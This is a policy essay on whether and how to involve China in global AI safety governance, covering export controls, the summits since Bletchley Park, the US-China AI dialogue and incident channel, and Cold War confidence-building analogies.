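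Air Street's examples of Chinese influence at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN body for telecoms standards, need a correction. Russia nominated Rashid Ismailov, the former Huawei executive who Air Street said China had pushed to lead the ITU in 2022. He lost to an American by 139 votes to 25. A better example is Zhao Houlin, the Chinese official who led the ITU for the eight years before that election. Huawei did promote a new internet protocol at the ITU, as Air Street wrote. Critics feared the protocol would give network operators far more control over users, and the ITU did not adopt it. Air Street also alleged that China made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted.

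Air Street said that democracies had blocked most of these efforts. This weakens its case, because the democracies did so as members of the same body as China, and they would have no vote in a rival body that China built without them.

The argument about motives is also weaker than it seems, because a party that wants control over everything has good reason to fear a machine it can't control. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) reports that Premier Li Qiang and foreign minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent loss of control. It also cites a major party decision that year that called for oversight of AI safety, and a study guide co-edited by Xi that connected this oversight to national security.

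The concern had grown by 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, a system might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Qing argued, much as Ellwood had, that no country can manage such risks alone because they cross borders.

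Chinese practice lags behind these warnings. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment, but much of the testing concerns political content. The safety framework is guidance rather than law. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 even though simple techniques could defeat the model's safeguards.

Qing's fear does not lead to limits on frontier AI either. An extract that Qiushi published later in November recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and insists that each country may choose its own way of governing AI. Qing blamed export controls and exclusive "clubs" for the lack of trust that holds back joint risk assessments. Chinese officials increasingly describe the danger as their Western counterparts do, which Vermeer thought was the most important condition,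 but they have not offered to let anyone inspect a Chinese laboratory.

### What talks could give away

Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who favoured a tougher line on China, worried that it would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing". Forrest and Devlin (2023) report in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* that he still called Sunak's invitation broadly good news. The former party leader Iain Duncan Smith was more critical, saying that the policy "smells of appeasement" and that engagement "only makes us look weak".

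The British government limited the first problem by inviting Chinese officials to one day of the summit and keeping the second for like-minded countries. A standing agreement would be harder to divide like this. Dodge and Hochberg warn that Atoms for Peace spread skills that some countries later used for weapons, and they expect talks on AI to do the same for China.

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) offers a more direct comparison, finding that complex nuclear safety techniques were harder to share. One was the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The Kennedy administration publicly described the idea in 1962, and the Soviet Union could learn from that without seeing an American warhead. When China asked for help with its own locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that detailed help would reveal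 too much about American weapons.

In AI, a shared testing standard would likewise give little away, but engineers who worked side by side to make a model obey its instructions would probably also make it more useful. Singer lists three kinds of cooperation that he thinks would leak little:

- arrangements for safety authorities to reach each other in an emergency;
- a commitment to stop developing models that pass certain levels of risk;
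- shared funding for independent research on verification.

He would have experts examine any more technical exchange case by case.

The complaint about legitimacy has no technical solution. Truss objected to welcoming a state that had used technology in "its oppression of millions", and an invitation does give that state some standing, even if the talks achieve nothing. Democracies have accepted this in nuclear talks because they thought the nuclear danger was worse. Excluding China also does less to deny it standing now that it has its own venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began work in Shanghai in 2026, according to Qiushi.

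### Would common rules help the follower?

China is behind in models and chips, and Dodge and Hochberg argue that it therefore gains whenever everyone has to slow down. This objection would apply even if China kept every promise. Whether it is right depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and, without a rule, both countries would progress at the same speed.

| Rule | What happens to the six-month lead |
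|---|---|
| Neither country may go beyond a fixed level of capability | It disappears six months after the United States reaches that level |
| Both countries halve their pace | It grows to 12 months, because China needs twice as long to cover the same ground |
| Both countries test every new model for 60 days | It stays at six months |
| Only the United States halves its pace, or China agrees to and secretly doesn't | It disappears after 12 months |

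Dodge and Hochberg are therefore right about a fixed ceiling, such as the one in the MIRI draft treaty, but wrong about rules that slow both countries in proportion. If China cheated by ignoring a shared speed limit, as in the last row, the United States would have a year to notice before falling behind, which gives even mediocre inspectors some time.

The claim that China, which trails America in AI, wants to slow America down is also hard to reconcile with what China has proposed. If that were its aim, China would ask for caps on training, but its plans contain none. It asks instead for open technology and an end to chip restrictions, which would speed up its own progress rather than slow America's.

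Each government now suspects that a slowdown would favour the other. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for frontier AI companies to slow down. Within days, Trump called the push a conspiracy that benefited China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

### Starting with a coalition

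Amodei is also the best-known advocate of a coalition-first approach, in which allied democracies agree on rules before offering membership to China. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he called this an "entente". The democracies would secure a clear lead in AI by moving fast, protecting their supply chain and keeping chips from their adversaries. They would use that lead to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported them. Eventually, even the adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete.

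By September 2026, Amodei was more worried about the speed of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He didn't insist on that order, so his plan leaves room for early talks with Beijing.

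Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as saying that the democracies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries. To protect that lead, he wanted to block sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China and crack down on distillation. But he said in a television interview that the United States and China could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons.

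Amodei's second essay, in November, proposed a legal limit on how fast AI could be used to build better AI. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thought the United States had other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He backed three bills to tighten export controls. A six-month lead would cover two or three such waits if China didn't impose its own.

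Supporters of bringing China in later can point to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which admitted China 27 years after agreeing on its rules. But the group's founders included the Soviet Union, and it worked because rivals who could all sell the dangerous technology agreed not to sell it to others. China is now a leading supplier of open-weight models, so leaving it out would be like forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group without the Soviet Union.

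A closer precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to communist countries during the Cold War. The restrictions slowed the Soviet Union down in some fields, but some companies evaded them. In the early 1980s, Japanese and Norwegian companies sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom also never tried to draw the Soviet Union into common rules, so it isn't evidence that excluding a country leads it to join later.

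For a coalition to bring China in later, its members would first have to agree among themselves. That looked doubtful in September, when the American president rejected a slowdown and, as Hsiao notes, European governments said halting AI was not an option. The coalition would also need something China wanted and could not make for itself, and Beijing would have to believe the offer of membership was genuine.

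Beijing's first reaction was discouraging. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the September essay as "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while also seeking to contain it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Xiao is right about the commercial interest, but it would also give Anthropic a reason to oppose slowing its own work.

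### Denying China the chips

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to forgo the agreement and build AI as fast as possible, while denying China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access, software and talent.

American policy has moved partway towards this. The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026, a rule announced by the US Commerce Department's export control bureau closed much of that gap. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule.

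Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to supply chips that they know will go to a data centre serving Chinese-owned companies above a computing-power threshold equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. American-owned buyers there are largely exempt.

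The rule also formally abolished most of a Biden-era regulation, including a category that would have controlled exports of some model weights. The US government has thus tightened control over what is needed to build a dangerous model while dropping a control on exporting the finished model.

China can still buy some good chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was the most advanced that China could get under licence. He added that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own, and that Chinese chips were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He argued that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

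Bessent's claim is most plausible for cyberattacks. Defenders with a better model can find flaws in software before attackers do, as users of Mythos Preview did. But the American lead protects only those who install the fixes in time, which some of the South Korean financial firms had not done. The lead offers less protection against pathogens, since a better American model would not stop an outbreak that somebody started with a Chinese one. It could also make loss of control more likely if the United States took less care in order to stay ahead.

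Four years of controls have not kept China from the frontier. Zhou Li's *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), a Chinese commentary, lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as evidence that the gap is closing. Zhou notes that all three companies published the models' weights and charge a fraction of American prices. The controls may still have slowed China, whose models might already have caught up without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

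Denial can also strengthen the motives it is meant to frustrate. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expected AI to match him at his own job within a year. Liu kept working on it because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped, and because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI. His reasoning fits the models of racing, in which hostility leads each side to take less care, though it is the reasoning of one researcher and not of a government.

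### How long a lead would have to last

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time making them safe. The tests of late 2026 put the American lead at four to nine months. If the United States may slow down by no more than its lead, it gains at most nine months. The rest of the year or two has to come from a longer American lead or a slowdown in China.

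Stricter controls could lengthen the American lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, estimates how much more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In one, Washington makes deals that let China rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on smuggling, remote access and H200 sales.

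A rough calculation can turn these ratios into months. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, close to its long-term rate, and that better algorithms triple what each operation achieves, as the MIRI draft assumes. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A country with equally good algorithms but r times less compute reaches any given level later by

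lag in years = ln r ÷ ln 12,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Policy | Chinese chip production | American advantage | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals, 2027 | – | 7 times | 9 months |
| Strict controls, 2027 | – | 12 times | 12 months |
| Deals, 2030 | Weak | 5 times | 8 months |
| Deals, 2030 | Strong | 3 times | 5 months |
| Strict controls, 2030 | Weak | 17 times | 14 months |
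| Strict controls, 2030 | Strong | 5 times | 8 months |

On these assumptions, strict controls would reach the lower end of Amodei's range in 2027. They would still be there in 2030 only if China's chip factories produced less than expected. A two-year lead would require 144 times as much compute, far more than in either scenario.

The calculation could be wrong in either direction. It uses each country's total compute as a guide to its largest training run, but a Chinese developer could concentrate its chips on one model. Distillation also shortens the lag, although it means that Chinese progress would slow somewhat if American progress did. In the other direction, extra compute might bring much larger gains with AI that improves itself than it has in past training. Goujon and Reynolds see this as the central disagreement. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect such AI to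 give the leader a decisive advantage, while Jensen Huang expects gradual change and thinks tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Goujon and Reynolds think a muddled policy between these two positions is most likely.

Denial also works only if the dangerous period ends before China can make enough good chips. In January Amodei argued that it would, because China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and the critical period would very likely fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years, and they expect ten only if enforcement becomes much better.

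China could react before then. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that an overwhelming American lead would make Beijing think its time to act was running out. He cites a 2025 report which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought the United States was about to secure a lasting advantage. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, so a war there would hurt both countries' AI industries.

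Even a successful policy of denial would only delay China. If the United States used the delay to find reliable ways of controlling advanced AI, it could then share those methods, and China would have its own reasons to adopt them. If the United States used the delay only to build stronger models, China would later reach the same dangerous level with no better idea of how to control its models.

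## What talks with China have produced since Bletchley Park

The United States talked to China about the risks of AI while restricting its access to chips. Those talks, and the wider meetings that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, are the best evidence so far on whether including China changes anything. In three years China signed several statements about AI and agreed with the United States to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but none of this is legally binding.

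### The summits

Sunak achieved his aim of a first international statement about the risks. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, shared the stage at the opening session with Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology (Henshall, 2023, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). That day their governments joined 26 others and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together.

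China was absent on the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023) reports that like-minded governments and leading AI companies agreed that day to work together on testing models before release. The summit's most practical agreement therefore left out China and its companies. China did take part in another result of the summit, an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, by nominating an expert to its advisory panel.

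Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the Bletchley Park summit. In *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government, he admitted that the summit's declaration was thin on detail. He still thought that no global rules would be "worthy of the name" without Beijing's signature, and that excluding China would not slow its AI development. These are reasons to invite China, but they don't show that signing the declaration changed what China did.

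In his speech, Wu defended the open release of AI models and claimed an equal right for all countries to develop AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took the claim of equal rights as a reference to American chip controls. He told Henshall that American diplomats often try to separate shared concerns, such as space debris and biological risks, from the wider rivalry, but that China won't. Robert Trager, one of the researchers who later proposed NPT+, was more hopeful, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the NPT while their relations were bad.

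The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went further than Bletchley but had less support from China. Chinese officials missed the leaders' video session and attended the ministers' meeting, but China signed neither group's statement. In theirs, the ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined 15 other companies in making voluntary commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework with its own risk thresholds, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

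In Paris in February 2025, China, France, India and dozens of other countries endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, although Britain had invited China to Bletchley Park less than 18 months earlier in the hope of a shared statement. The British government said the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. China's signature is weak evidence of its attitude to frontier safety, because the text contained little about catastrophic risks.

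China, the United States and Britain were among more than 80 countries that endorsed a voluntary declaration at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States endorsed the declaration despite this position, which suggests that the declaration required little.

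| Forum | China | United States | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Attended the first day and signed | Signed | More summits and a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Attended the ministers' meeting but signed neither statement | Signed both | Voluntary company commitments, including Z.ai's |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Not a member | Founding member | Joint testing exercises |
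| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Refused, as did Britain | The next summit, in India |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, from August 2025 | Supported both | Voted against the panel's membership | A 40-member panel and a plan for yearly talks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary cooperation |

### Where the testing happens, and where everyone has a seat

China has never belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, which does the most practical work. Nine countries and the European Union launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024 so that their institutes could test the same models and compare methods. Belfield hoped that an international agency would grow out of it. China presented its own counterpart, an association of existing research bodies, around the time of the Paris summit. Since China has not taken part in the network, there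 is no record of whether it would share honest results there or, as Air Street Press feared, try to weaken the standards.

China has taken part in almost all of the UN's work on AI. In 2024 it supported an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to use the technology. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance without a vote. The following February, 117 countries, including China, voted to appoint the panel's 40 experts. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority.

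The panel assesses evidence and cannot set rules, so China gave up nothing by voting for it. China participated most in the forums that required least. It may be avoiding demanding commitments, but Western governments also excluded it from the testing agreement at Bletchley Park, and nobody knows what it would have done if included.

### What the two presidents agreed

Direct talks between the United States and China began separately from the summits. Two weeks after Bletchley Park, Xi and President Biden met near San Francisco and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University. The two governments had probably been preparing for this anyway, so Britain's invitation to China deserves little credit. The first round took place on 14 May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. American officials raised China's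 misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions, and there was no second round while Biden was in office.

The most precise result came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It does not cover AI that detects a supposed attack or recommends a response. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, called the agreement an important point of convergence but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

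Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and their officials described the results differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to launch a government dialogue on AI | The same |
| Washington, September | A new "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November, and a channel for incidents | The two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI"; AI must stay under human control; agreement on a channel for incidents |
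| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for human control of AI in general |

The May agreement was low-key. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's official summary mentioned their competition over technology. Treasury Secretary Bessent made the dialogue public, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed it the following week, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

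In September, the two governments went further, agreeing to set up an AI safety channel and promising to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that they did not explain which incidents would be serious enough for the AI channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, but Chinese officials continued to call it AI.

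The accounts of Shenzhen also differ, more importantly, on when a human must be involved in military decisions. Bessent told CNBC, in remarks reported by AsiaOne, that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described an agreement that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Some warships have guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. The first rule would forbid an AI system from doing this, while the second would allow it. The second would also let an officer approve an operation and leave AI to choose every target.

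Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains neither version. It reports that Xi called for human control of AI, but doesn't mention military decisions or suggest that Trump agreed. Official summaries leave things out, so the omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong. But both governments published the 2024 nuclear commitment, which makes it harder for either to deny. More than a week after Shenzhen, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

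### Has the dialogue met?

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had just held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Because the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a treasury secretary speaks for the American side, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

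The next session was due by November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The magazine still said the next session was scheduled for that month. It is unclear whether it took place.

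Most of the substance was still undecided. A source involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that officials had run out of time in September. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* set out possible topics for November. The two sides would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report.

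Unofficial talks had already covered some of these subjects. More than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai in November 2025 to discuss how to sort AI risks into levels and what each side meant by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The same two subjects appeared on Yuyuan Tantian's list ten months later. The unofficial talks may have put them there, since preparing subjects for officials is one of the main purposes of such meetings, but the overlap doesn't prove it.

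### Building confidence without limiting anything

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) argues that people should not judge these agreements as arms control. She points out that the dialogue and the channel restrain neither country's AI development, leave the balance of power unchanged, and have no enforcement or verification. She treats them as confidence-building measures, which can still make an accident less likely to turn into a conflict. The Cold War offers two well-known examples of such measures.

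The first is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took the Americans nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, which used text so that each side could translate accurately and think before it replied. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, in the Mediterranean. American aircraft took off to help it, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying towards the war zone.

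The second is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet ships had been following each other closely, sometimes aiming their guns at each other, and had collided several times. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set out signals for manoeuvring near each other and required advance warning of dangerous exercises. Naval officers from both countries met every year to go through complaints, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. Serious incidents became less common, though neither navy gave up any ships.

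Both measures worked partly because the people involved knew what had happened. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, and naval officers on both sides could recognise a dangerous turn. After an AI incident, a government may not know what the system did, or may learn of it late from a private company, so it may be unable to say reliably that the incident was an accident. The two governments also lack an agreed list of dangerous AI behaviour like the one their navies had for ships, which is why the definitions on Yuyuan Tantian's list matter so much.

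A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. In 1998 China and the United States agreed to regular consultations on safety at sea, but when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, Chinese officials did not take American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), explains that Chinese officials will not speak to the Americans until top leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

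The AI channel may avoid part of this problem. Y. Tony Yang reports in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026) that for now it seems to be little more than an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. He Lifeng is senior enough to reach Xi quickly. But neither man is an AI specialist, and the line could stop working when one of them leaves office.

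Given Lonergan's distinction, Dodge and Hochberg's objection that China would cheat on an AI treaty is not a fair criticism of these agreements, because an incident channel sets no limit for China to break. By the same distinction, supporters of including China can't count the channel as progress towards strict rules. The hotline came two months before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but fear left by the Cuban crisis helps to explain both, so the first did not necessarily lead to the second.

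### Red lines or early warning

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted the September talks to produce firmer commitments, and each published proposals shortly before the Washington summit, which AsiaOne summarised. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. If an autonomous system malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions, the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He would also protect energy, finance and health systems, and set up a dedicated military hotline.

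Jiang adds that the two countries need a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise they could use the term for different amounts of autonomy. Bessent's two descriptions of the Shenzhen understanding show how easily that could happen, even within one government.

Each side would give up little in peacetime by accepting these red lines, and both have a strong interest in keeping them. But compliance would be hard to check, because an investigator who found malicious software in a command network might never learn whether a person or an AI system had launched it. Neither government has endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to handle them, since its foreign ministry's arms control department is also responsible for AI, while in Washington several agencies share the work.

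Yang thinks the Cold War hotline is the wrong template for most AI risks. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states, stay in known places and are controlled through a chain of command, while AI models spread through markets. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of use in February 2026 to a majority in September. American companies use them too. A call between two governments doesn't help a hospital in a third country that runs a flawed model. Yang therefore recommends treating AI risk like a pathogen and building an early-warning system.

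International disease rules give an idea of how such a system could work. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that detects an unusual outbreak answers four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread across borders?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. A similar test for AI would settle much of what the September agreement left open, and it would let countries such as South Korea, not just the two great powers, send and receive warnings.

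The comparison works especially well for published weights and security flaws, because the danger spreads and many countries need the same information. It works less well for a secret laboratory accident, because outsiders may never find out that a developer lost control of a model and then regained it, whereas an outbreak eventually shows up in hospitals abroad. Governments can also hide outbreaks despite their duty to report them, as Chinese officials did early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

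An early-warning system would also depend on countries staying in it, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026. But governments could have both the hotline and the warning system, because they solve different problems. The hotline would stop one nuclear power from mistaking an accident for an attack, and the warning system would help everyone else protect themselves.

### The missing party changes

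In 2023 Western politicians argued over whether to include China in discussions of global AI rules, but in Shenzhen the American president rejected such rules. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

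A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, when asked whether the US-China dialogue was enough (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

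Ellwood's second step still holds, since the danger can still grow under rules that don't cover a major developer. But the developer most likely to be missing from global rules is now the United States, which has the most capable models. In the invented example with equal risks for both countries, leaving out the United States does as much damage as leaving out China, and it does more if the danger comes mainly from losing control of the most advanced systems. Inviting China would not bring in the United States, so a British MP who wanted "total buy-in" in 2026 would have to begin by persuading Washington.

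American refusal is less of an obstacle to a deal with China alone than to a global one. Trump rejected global regulation while his officials were negotiating directly with Beijing, and the two countries account for most of the risk from frontier AI. A bilateral deal would be closer to arms control between Washington and Moscow than to a universal treaty, but it would still need an American president willing to accept some limits. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could go first while federal cooperation was slow, but a state can't negotiate arms control with China.

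The reversal also makes China's position easier to maintain. A government risks little by praising global rules when it expects its rival to block them. Gromyko's disarmament plan of 1946 similarly required little of the Soviet Union, which had no bombs to destroy. Drexel suggested in 2023 that if export controls made it impossible for China to keep up with the Americans, it might push for strict safety measures to slow them down, but China has not done so yet.

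### What China's words have cost it

A promise is informative if it leads a government to do something it would otherwise have avoided. China's promises on AI have required almost nothing of that kind. Neither China nor the United States wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, and China's leaders already kept tight personal control of their arsenal. The summit declarations allowed every signatory to carry on as before, and using the incident channel will be hard only when one side has an embarrassing incident to report.

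China has been more careful with more specific texts. It did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. In September 2024 it declined to endorse a plan for responsible military AI that about 60 countries supported. The plan called for human control of everything critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Two months later China accepted the narrower sentence agreed with Biden. In February 2026 neither China nor the United States joined a further declaration on military AI. China's refusals suggest it reads these documents closely and takes at least some of them seriously.

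Z.ai's promise in Seoul had the clearest practical test, because in 2026 the company published GLM-5.3 despite the model's weak safeguards. Whether this broke the promise depends on thresholds the company set for itself. Governments could give the Seoul commitments some force by requiring their companies to accept thresholds from an outside body, but neither Beijing nor Washington has agreed to such a body.

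Three years of talks also test the idea that China should join early because its policy was still flexible. Chinese officials now speak more openly about losing control of AI. But in 2026 Chinese diplomats were still saying much the same about open models and equal access to technology as Wu had at the Bletchley summit. Either the GovAI participants overestimated China's flexibility on these issues, or the summits offered too little for China to change its position.

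The AI talks have so far included no bargain like the ones that produced China's most effective nuclear promises. Washington has not, for instance, offered China chips in return for no longer publishing dangerous model weights, and Beijing has not proposed such a deal. So the record gives little support to the view that inviting China would change its conduct, but it doesn't show that China would refuse a serious bargain.

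A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was due in Miami in December 2026. An agreed list of reportable incidents would be a modest result, but it would be China's first promise to the United States on AI whose breach outsiders could detect. If a Chinese or American model then caused serious harm abroad and its government had not reported it, the other government would know that the channel had failed.
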